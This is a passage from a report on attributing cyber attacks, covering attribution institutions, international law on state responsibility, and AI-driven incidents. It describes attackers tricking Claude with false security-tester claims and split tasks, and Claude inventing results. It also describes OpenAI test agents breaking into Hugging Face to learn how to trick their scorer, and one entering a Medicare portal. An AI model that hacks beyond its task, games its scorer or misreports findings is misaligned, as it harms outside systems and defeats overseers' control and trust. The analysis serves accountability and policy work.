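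Eichensehr defends this untidy system. In June 2016 the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Other companies soon agreed, and the US government followed in October. In 2018 the US indicted Russian intelligence officers, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued statements. Each accuser could act without waiting for the others. Different accusers may also persuade different audiences, since a researcher who distrusts a terse government statement might accept a company's detailed report. Rival companies also have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

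This cross-checking is less independent than one might expect from the number of accusers. Davis and colleagues report that CrowdStrike shared its DNC data with other companies and with several US intelligence agencies. Agreement among people who examined the same data helps check the analysis but offers little protection if the data are incomplete or misleading. Eichensehr also acknowledges that governments sometimes give companies the information behind apparently private accusations. An accused state may then be unable to tell who is really accusing it.

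Other researchers have proposed a single international body. In a study sponsored by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation designed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments. Microsoft's own 2016 proposal included government experts and was modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Grindal and colleagues call for a transnational attribution institution but leave its structure open, suggesting that a loose network might be enough.

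| Proposal | Who would decide | Evidence | Standard of proof | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attributors (Eichensehr) | Companies, researchers and governments, each separately | Whatever each accuser has and is willing to publish | Each accuser sets its own | Accusers have commercial or political motives and may share the same data |
| RAND consortium (Davis and colleagues) | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research groups | The victim's network data, plus what others volunteer | A stated level of confidence under published analytic standards | It could not count on government intelligence |
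| Microsoft | Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical evidence that members contribute | Consensus | Rival states might never agree |
| Internet Governance Project (Grindal and colleagues) | Left open | Forensic evidence that outsiders can review | Left open, but rival states should find the result credible | States and companies have little reason to fund it or share data |

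RAND's design is the most detailed. Only a victim could ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose its cases, perhaps by letting a minority of members put a case on the agenda, as the US Supreme Court does. Members would first analyse the evidence separately and then seek a consensus, publishing a minority opinion if they disagreed. Interested parties would have a fixed period to respond before publication. The consortium would have no power to punish anyone or recommend punishment, which Davis and colleagues think would protect its credibility.

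Proponents of publishing attribution evidence and leaving states out of the process cite international investigations of two physical attacks, the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, but the published technical evidence persuaded most outsiders. But governments took part in both investigations, so the cases are better support for publishing evidence than for leaving states out.

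Excluding governments would make the consortium easier to set up and harder for any one state to steer. It would also limit the consortium to cases that companies can solve, where the existing system already does fairly well. Grindal and colleagues also argue that a state has little reason to fund a body that might expose its own spies, and that a security company has little reason to give away data it can sell. They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which relies on its own laboratory and more than 20 certified laboratories in different countries. A similar network could examine copies of the same digital evidence, but someone would still need to provide it.

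These proposals could coexist with the current system. Eichensehr wants many attributors to remain even if an international body is created, partly because a new institution would need years to earn a reputation. An independent body would then be most useful in disputed cases, where it could examine confidential evidence that an accuser would not publish. RAND's consortium could do this only if its members signed confidentiality agreements and outsiders trusted their summary.

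### Chinese criticism of American practice

American accusers often assume their audience is a neutral public. In Levite and colleagues, two Chinese contributors describe how these accusations look to the Chinese government, which is the target of most of them.

Fan Yang, an international lawyer at Xiamen University, argues that many public accusations are "ill-substantiated", meaning they lack adequate evidence or a sound legal argument for holding the accused state responsible. Few governments have the technical ability to check a claim, and no clear international rule punishes a false one, so nothing restrains a capable state that wants to blame an adversary. Fan proposes that accusers hold confidential talks with the accused before going public, with a time limit so the accused cannot stall. They should then publish enough evidence for others to cross-check, normally to a "clear and convincing"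 standard, and may have to answer for mistakes. The United States and Britain reject the idea that international law obliges them to disclose evidence.

Lu's criticism is more political. He argues that the United States can use the records of internet and financial companies in its territory, which China cannot inspect, and that it indicts foreign officials under domestic law for hacking that resembles its own intelligence work. In his view, it also benefits from accusations by companies and newspapers without answering for their errors. Lu cites a 2018 Bloomberg story that China had hidden spyware in hardware from the American company Supermicro. Apple told Congress the story was false. He recommends a waiting period before public accusations and a United Nations body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

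The complaint about unequal access to evidence is strong, because an accused state cannot test evidence it never sees. The charge of recklessness has less support. In the same volume, Bateman reports finding no case in which the American government attributed a cyber operation to a state and was later proved wrong. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the evidence that would expose an error is often secret. Lu's Supermicro example concerns a news story rather than an official accusation. His better example is the American warnings about Chinese interference in the 2020 election, which a later intelligence report contradicted. Bateman also criticises the Trump administration's public account of China's intentions in that election, but classes it as misrepresenting China's visible behaviour rather than as a false attribution.

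More evidence might not produce agreement. Lu concedes that a government will probably deny its intelligence agency's involvement however convincing the proof is. Publishing the evidence would matter mainly to third countries, which might join sanctions if it persuaded them.

China now makes such accusations too, although Lu wrote that it had hardly ever done so. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. If more countries make accusations, agreed standards of evidence would become more useful to the United States too.

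### Whether naming a state changes its behaviour

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is the best-known evidence that accusations can work. Many American analysts believe that public attribution, indictments and the threat of sanctions together persuaded China to sign it. Officials and security companies then saw less Chinese hacking of American targets. But the security company FireEye traced the decline back to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and thought that Chinese military reforms had also contributed. The same kinds of analysis later showed Chinese hacking returning to its earlier level. Bateman notes that some analysts blame this resurgence on the wider breakdown in relations, while others think the United States never deterred the hacking.

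Later cases give little sign of lasting change. In May 2023 the United States and its allies exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered American infrastructure. The FBI disrupted the group's network of hijacked routers the following winter, but the company SecurityScorecard reported in November 2024 that the group was rebuilding it. The group lost equipment and time but continued its operation, much as happened after Mandiant's report in 2013.

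Bateman distinguishes this national policy from the choices of individual hackers, borrowing Eichensehr's terms "macro-level" and "micro-level" deterrence. An indictment may stop a hacker from travelling or finding a legitimate job, even if the government carries on. He cautions that nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure either effect well. Published incidents are only a fraction of the total, naming usually comes with sanctions, indictments or secret counterattacks, and nobody can observe attacks that a government decided not to launch. The record is therefore good evidence that accusation alone does not stop espionage, but weak evidence about whether accusation prevents more destructive attacks.

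### Anthropic's GTG-1002 accusation

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, of using the company's Claude Code tool to run a spying campaign that it said it had detected in mid-September. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it had succeeded against a handful of them. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

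The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude instances then explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

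Anthropic made separate claims about what happened in the hacking campaign, how much of it AI did, and who was responsible. As Claude's provider, it could see the operators' instructions and the model's responses, so its records were good evidence of the hacking. The estimate of AI's share is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. An agent may send thousands of requests to scan a network, while a person makes the one decision to steal the network's data. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but explained very little in its report about how it reached that conclusion.

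Security researchers quickly pointed out gaps in the report. It named no victims and, unlike Mandiant's 2013 report, contained no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that defenders look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, criticised this omission. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without giving evidence that others could verify. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else could. Critics also suspected a marketing motive, since the report advertised both Claude's power and Anthropic's skill in catching its misuse.

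Anthropic's public reply was limited. The day after publication, it corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The difference is large but does not affect the attribution. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and reported receiving no answer.

Criminals and activists now use AI to run attacks in the same way, which resolves Tentler's doubt about what AI could do. It does not show whether GTG-1002 worked for China. If anything, the attribution now depends more on the evidence that Anthropic withheld, because an advanced AI-run campaign is no longer a sign of state involvement.

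An independent body could check much of this. With access to Anthropic's logs, it could count the human and AI steps again, using a published definition. It could ask the organisations Anthropic notified whether they found matching activity on their own networks. It could also compare the operators' addresses, accounts and working hours with those of known Chinese groups. Such checks might confirm the operation and identify its operators, but linking them to a particular government agency might still require intelligence from a state.

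RAND's consortium, as designed, would not fit this case well because only victims could request an investigation, and the main witness here was the company whose product the attackers had used. The victims may also have preferred to stay anonymous. A body for AI incidents would need to accept cases from model providers and protect the other customers whose conversations appear in the same records.

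### When the accuser is a competitor

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill another company's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account might not have looked unusual.

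Anthropic gave more of its reasoning when it accused Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude than it had for GTG-1002. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the company relied on matching internet addresses, data about the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and said it had high confidence in all three attributions. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary customers' traffic. This makes attribution harder, because some of the network's requests came from people unconnected to the accused companies.

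The US government made a similar accusation in September. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had targeted models from several American developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". The agencies' support makes the accusation more credible, but how much more depends on whether they had their own evidence or relied on the American companies' records.

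Anthropic's motives are mixed. It competes with the companies it accused, and its February statement also called for rapid action by policymakers. Its accusations may still be true, and the victim of copying will often be the only one with the records to prove it. But Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask it for more evidence than a disinterested investigator would need.

The records can also support different explanations. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleged in September, some of the traffic served those customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that this allegedly exposed sensitive military and government information. A company could also keep Claude's answers for training, but the number of exchanges alone would not show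 that it did.

The totals also need care because they cover different periods. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in only 14 days of July. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its average daily rate was more than three times as high, at about 860,000 exchanges compared with 250,000.

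The February accusation also appears not to have stopped the practice. Moonshot alone had more exchanges in those three months than Anthropic had originally attributed to all three companies, although better detection or a different observation period may explain part of the increase. Technical defences seem to have been more effective. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data to collect, but this too is the company's assessment of its own work.

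An independent investigator could start by checking whether the addresses, payments and request patterns in Anthropic's account records led to the accused developers. It could ask the other companies that had seen the same actors for their evidence separately, and examine a random sample of the traffic to estimate how much came from unrelated customers. Anthropic would qualify as a victim under RAND's rules, so it could request the investigation, but neither Anthropic nor its competitors should take part in judging the case.

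Proving that a developer trained on Claude's answers would require more. Similar answers from two models are suggestive, but Claude's writing is all over the internet, and the developer could have collected it there. The best evidence would be the accused company's training data and records, but the company has commercial reasons to keep them secret, and a foreign investigator could not compel it to produce them. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying is even harder to check. Neither company's records might show what officials in Beijing knew, and if American intelligence has such evidence, an outside investigator would be unable to examine it, as the sceptics were after the Sony attack.

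## Legal responsibility, from hired hackers to AI agents

A government can accuse another state of a cyber attack without making a legal case, but it needs one to claim reparation or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but that a state may use to make another state stop a wrong. To make its case, the government must show that the attack counts as the other state's own conduct and that it breached an international obligation. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law.

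### When a hacker acts for a state

A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, police and intelligence agencies (Article 4). Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity. For example, the state is still responsible if one of its military hackers attacks the wrong country against orders. Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company authorized to run prisons.

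Most hired hackers come under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it (Article 11). After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible for the occupation once its leaders had approved it and decided to continue it, but did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. A government that merely applauds patriotic hackers has probably not adopted their conduct.

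Xu Zewei and other contractors are accused of break-ins in the Microsoft Exchange case. Under these rules, China is responsible for any break-ins that its officials directed, but not for any that the contractors carried out for their own profit, even if they used the same tools on the same day.

### Effective control and overall control

Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the contras' abuses could not be attributed to the United States, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that American support did not meet this test even though it included financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting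 their targets and planning their operations as a whole.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to finance, train or equip the group and also help organise or plan its general military activity, but it did not have to direct each operation.

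Suppose State A pays a hacking group's wages and rents its servers. The group chooses its own targets and shuts down a water company in State B. A did not direct the attack, so it did not have effective control. If A only supplied money, it did not have overall control either. Now suppose A's officers also help plan the group's campaigns but had no part in the attack on the water company. If the group is well organised, A probably has overall control but still lacks effective control. For a loose collective of volunteers who meet online, the judges in the Tadić case would have required specific instructions or later approval from A.

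Effective control is the prevailing test for state responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ILC's commentary follows the Nicaragua case, and that the ICJ reaffirmed that test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The court accepted that overall control might help decide whether a conflict is international, the question in the Tadić case, but thought it stretched state responsibility too far.

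The stricter test protects states from being held responsible for everything their clients do. It also benefits a government that funds hackers and deliberately avoids asking what they are planning. But a state is still responsible for its own support. The ICJ held that the United States had used force unlawfully by arming and training the contras, and had intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by funding them. State B could therefore complain about A's payments even if it could not hold A responsible for the attack itself.

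### What evidence the accuser needs

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the most influential account of how international law applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Estonia, convened the independent group of lawyers who wrote the manual, which is not legally binding. They applied the ILC's rules to hackers and adopted effective control as the test for groups outside the state.

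The lawyers set no fixed standard of proof. A state considering a response should act as a reasonable state would, weighing how reliable, direct and specific its information is, and should be surer of its evidence when it alleges a graver wrong. This resembles a probability threshold that rises with the harm a mistake would do. The lawyers also thought that tracing an attack to a government's computers was usually not enough to attribute it to that government, since an outsider might have hijacked them. They found no general duty to publish evidence, but thought it might be wise.

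Acting reasonably does not fully protect a government that misattributes an attack. According to the ILC's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment was mistaken. A state that only accuses another publicly takes much less legal risk.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that accusations that states committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They added that tracing an operation to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In 2021 another UN group, with experts from 25 countries, repeated both points and advised governments to consider the technical details, the scale and effects of the incident, its wider context and the results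 of consultations with the other state.

Neither group said how much evidence would substantiate an accusation or who had to see it. The reports give some support to Fan Yang's argument that accusers should consult the accused and show their evidence, but they do not make this a legal duty. A government can show its evidence only to allies and still claim to have complied.

### Due diligence

When nobody can prove who carried out an attack, the victim may still have a claim against the state whose territory the attacker used. The classic case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used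 for acts that violate the rights of other states.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applied this duty of due diligence to cyber operations. According to the manual, a state that knows of an operation from its territory must take all feasible measures to stop it if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. A state can also breach the duty if it should have known of the operation, but most of the experts who drafted the manual rejected a general duty to monitor networks. Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding. France and Germany accept that it is binding, while Britain has said that state practice does not yet establish a specific rule for cyberspace. The UN experts listed it among voluntary norms.

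Due diligence is less unfair to weak states than it might seem, because a government without the specialists or equipment to stop an attack does not breach the duty by failing to stop it. The UN experts suggested in 2021 that such a government could ask other states or companies for help. Much of the burden also falls on rich countries, because attackers often rent good servers there. In the HAFNIUM case, American authorities would have had to act if a foreign victim had alerted them.

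These limits are difficult to apply. A poor country may be unable to check a technical complaint from a powerful one, and its slow response may look like complicity. Some governments also claim a right to act on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack, so a finding that a weak state did nothing wrong might not protect it. A victim can reduce both problems by offering technical help with its complaint, because a state that refuses workable help will find it harder to plead incapacity.

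### Healey's spectrum

In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Jason Healey argued that policymakers often need to know which nation is to blame more than they need to know who carried out the attack. He proposed a scale of ten degrees of national responsibility, which Lin later adapted. The last column of the table below compares these degrees with the ILC's articles.

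| Healey's category | What the government does | Does the attack count as the state's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it | No |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | No |
| Ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | No, but the state may breach due diligence |
| Encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy | Not unless it adopts the attack |
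| Shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Not on that basis alone |
| Coordinated | Suggests operational details to them | Depends on its control of the operation |
| Ordered | Directs proxies to attack | Yes |
| Rogue-conducted | Has lost control of the official forces that attack | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
| Executed | Attacks with its own forces | Yes |
| Integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together | Yes, for its forces and the proxies it directs |

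Healey's scale makes it possible to put pressure on governments that avoid giving orders. After online attacks disrupted Estonia in 2007, Russia refused Estonia's request for legal help in tracing people in Russia. Estonia could not prove that the Kremlin had ordered anything, but under Healey's scale it could still blame Russia for ignoring or encouraging the attacks.

Healey's spectrum is stricter than due diligence toward weak states. It assigns some responsibility to a government that cooperates but lacks the means to stop an attack, whereas due diligence does not require a state to do what it cannot. Outsiders may also struggle to tell inability from indifference, and could move a poor country from "inadequate" to "ignored" on a guess. A powerful country that ignores attacks can more easily withstand the resulting pressure. The spectrum is therefore useful for deciding how to treat a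 government, but placing a government on it does not establish that the government broke the law.

The approach still requires attribution. To decide whether a government ignored, encouraged or coordinated an attack, investigators need evidence about what its officials knew and did.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

All these rules assume that somebody chose to attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, without being told to. The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out that an autonomous agent system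 was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.

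The two companies identified the source by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, and publicly named its own models as the source the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

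The technical attribution is unusually strong here because two organisations collected the evidence separately, and OpenAI accepted responsibility despite having an interest in denying it. But Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been notified. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have needed much longer to work out whose agents they were.

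OpenAI ended the tests, locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack, and brought in CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which are more direct evidence of an intruder's purpose than investigators usually have. OpenAI had described the break-in as a search for the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and that the break-in was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

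Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### The Medicare portal

Australia waited much longer to learn of a similar incident. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of its agents' past activity and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

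OpenAI sent its notice to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government was responsible for part of the delay, but OpenAI was responsible for most of it, including four weeks in which it had already documented the breach.

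Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he criticised both the delay and the manner of the notification, and that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government said the agent had obtained no personal information.

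Nobody disputed whose agent it was, but some security researchers doubted that it had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password, so the agent might simply have followed the site's directions. OpenAI's email, which became public later, described a way of making the server carry out instructions, which the agent had used to read parts of internal program files and to create a test file. That makes misuse of the site more likely, but neither the guest entrance nor the email settles whether the access was unlawful. Even when the source is certain, a legal question remains open if nobody has established what the source did wrong.

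### Intention and control

Hacking offences usually require a person to access a computer intentionally, and often to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently intended neither intrusion. The agents pursued goals and in the Hugging Face case wrote about deceiving the scorer, but the law does not treat an agent as a person who can commit a crime. Where an offence requires intent or knowledge, prosecutors may be unable to prove it unless they can show that somebody at the company knew what the agents were doing and let it continue.

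Control looks more promising, since OpenAI set the agents' tasks and could switch them off. But if courts applied the effective control test to agents, OpenAI would not be responsible, which would be a strange result. OpenAI equipped its agents and gave them a goal without directing them to attack Hugging Face, much as the United States supported the contras without directing their abuses.

The analogy between the contras and AI agents fails because the contras were people who could answer for their own conduct. An agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, so treating it as an independent group would leave nobody responsible. It makes more sense to treat an agent as an instrument of whoever runs it. Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states. They argue that if a military cyber unit uses an autonomous system, the unit's conduct is the state's under Article 4, whether or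 not the state controlled each action. Article 8 matters only if the state gives the system to a group outside its own organs.

### Causation and foreseeability

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines what should follow when a state's AI system causes harm the state did not intend. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Buchan argues that a state can breach this rule without intending to use force against its victim, though most writers who have considered the matter disagree. He points out that the text does not mention intention and that no state had made it a requirement in its published position on cyber operations. Requiring intention would also excuse a state whose drone killed people in a neighbouring country because of faulty image recognition.

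Buchan relies on causation to keep this responsibility within bounds. He keeps it separate from legal attribution. Causation determines which effects of its conduct the state must answer for, and it has two parts:

- *Factual causation* asks whether the harm would have happened but for the state's conduct.
- *Legal causation* asks whether the connection is close enough to justify responsibility. Buchan's preferred test is whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm.

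A state is responsible if it sends a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes into a village, but not if unforeseeable weather causes the crash. The same test applies when a third party interferes. A state that should have known its drone was easy to jam is responsible if someone jams it, but an unprecedented attack could break the chain of causation. A state that has barely tested its system can foresee almost any failure, so it cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

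Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, similarly argued in March 2026 that techniques for manipulating AI systems are now so well documented that states can rarely call them unforeseeable.

Buchan's argument for dropping intention is reasonable but not conclusive. States may have left intention out of their statements because they took it for granted, or because they were thinking of deliberate attacks. His test also brings back some of the uncertainty he wants to avoid, since people can disagree about what a reasonable state would have foreseen. And it applies only to force, which he limits to serious harm. Even if a state had run the agents that entered Hugging Face, the known damage would probably not be serious enough to qualify. The victim's state would have to rely on another rule, such as respect for its sovereignty.

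The two-part test works fairly well for thinking about private developers. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using a technique that one of them had devised. If any one agent had stopped, others would probably have continued, but the attack depended on OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation, so that decision is the conduct to examine. Other people's conduct was also necessary, including that of users who had left their Hugging Face credentials exposed online, so too many people would be responsible if factual causation were enough.

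Foreseeability narrows the list of potentially responsible parties to those who had reason to expect trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. The company's technical report shows that staff linked the alert to the hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

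These warnings make a good case that a careful developer would have foreseen some attack on outside systems by July, though perhaps not its scale. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communications at the time. That matters less under an objective test, which depends on what a reasonable company would have understood from the same information. The case is weaker for the Medicare breach, which came before both alerts and began with an ordinary research task. Now that both incidents are public, any developer would find it much harder to claim surprise.

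When a customer deploys an agent, the division of responsibility between customer and developer can depend on what each could have foreseen. The developer knows more about how the model behaves under pressure, while the deployer chooses the agent's task, its tools and the systems it can reach. A deployer that ignores the developer's warnings and gives an agent unrestricted internet access has a weaker excuse than one that follows the instructions but whose agent fails because of a defect only the developer knew about. An agent identifier could show which deployer to question, but it would not determine how to divide responsibility.

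### Technical, operational and command attribution

Malik and colleagues use the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which splits responsibility for an autonomous cyber operation into three findings. *Technical attribution* establishes which state's system acted, *operational attribution* establishes who deployed it, and *command attribution* establishes whether the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out. Investigators can establish one without the others. "Operational" means something different in Rid and Buchanan's Q Model.

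The paper applies its framework to NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. American prosecutors linked it to six Russian military intelligence officers through reused code and infrastructure, which resolves the technical question. But no public record shows who authorised its spread beyond Ukraine. For Stuxnet, too, the technical evidence is strong but no order has been published.

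The separation is just as useful in the OpenAI case. The technical finding is secure because both companies' records match. On the operational side, the public knows that OpenAI ran the evaluation, but Forlini notes that the company did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions are the closest equivalent to the orders investigators look for in a hired-hacker case. On the command question, OpenAI's report only partly explains who knew about the warnings and had the power to stop the tests.

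The command test is the framework's weakest part as a statement of law. It comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control. Software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, and most intrusions are not war crimes. Malik and colleagues cite a Yugoslav tribunal ruling that knowledge of just any risk does not make a commander liable. The Rome Statute has a broader standard, but a commander who knows what a system could do may still have had no warning of what it was about to do. The framework is more convincing as a list of facts to establish than as a test of criminal liability.

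Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty rule that would make a state responsible for harm an autonomous cyber weapon causes while acting within its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that it had met a standard of human control and that the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits. This exception could weaken existing law, under which a state is already responsible for officials who disobey their instructions. There seems little reason to treat the state more leniently when those officials use a weapon that exceeds its programmed limits.

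### A company's liability and a state's

OpenAI's responsibility does not make the United States responsible. The company is not an organ of the American government, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was exercising governmental authority or following official instructions, or that the government adopted the intrusions as its own. The duty of due diligence does not make the United States responsible either, because American authorities had no opportunity to stop the intrusions. The attack on Hugging Face had ended before the company reported it, and in June even OpenAI does not seem to have known about the Medicare breach. If a military laboratory had run the same agents, their conduct would count as the state's, and the remaining question would be which international obligation the state had breached.

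A victim of a private company can sue it under domestic law without proving that a state was involved. For a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The warnings in June and July would be useful evidence of carelessness. The loss could be harder to establish, because American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and much of Hugging Face's harm was the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems. A claim between states rests instead on international obligations. A government usually brings it, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted the court's authority.

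In Australia, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers both reporting obligations and criminal offences. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. These include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

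Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI agents would remove the need to prove a guilty mind, and the main question would be whether the developer's precautions were good enough. Much would depend on who had to prove that, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A reporting deadline would deal more directly with the 83 days that Australia waited, provided that it ran from when the developer should have discovered the breach. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting breaches by not looking for them.

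## Verifying claims about AI development

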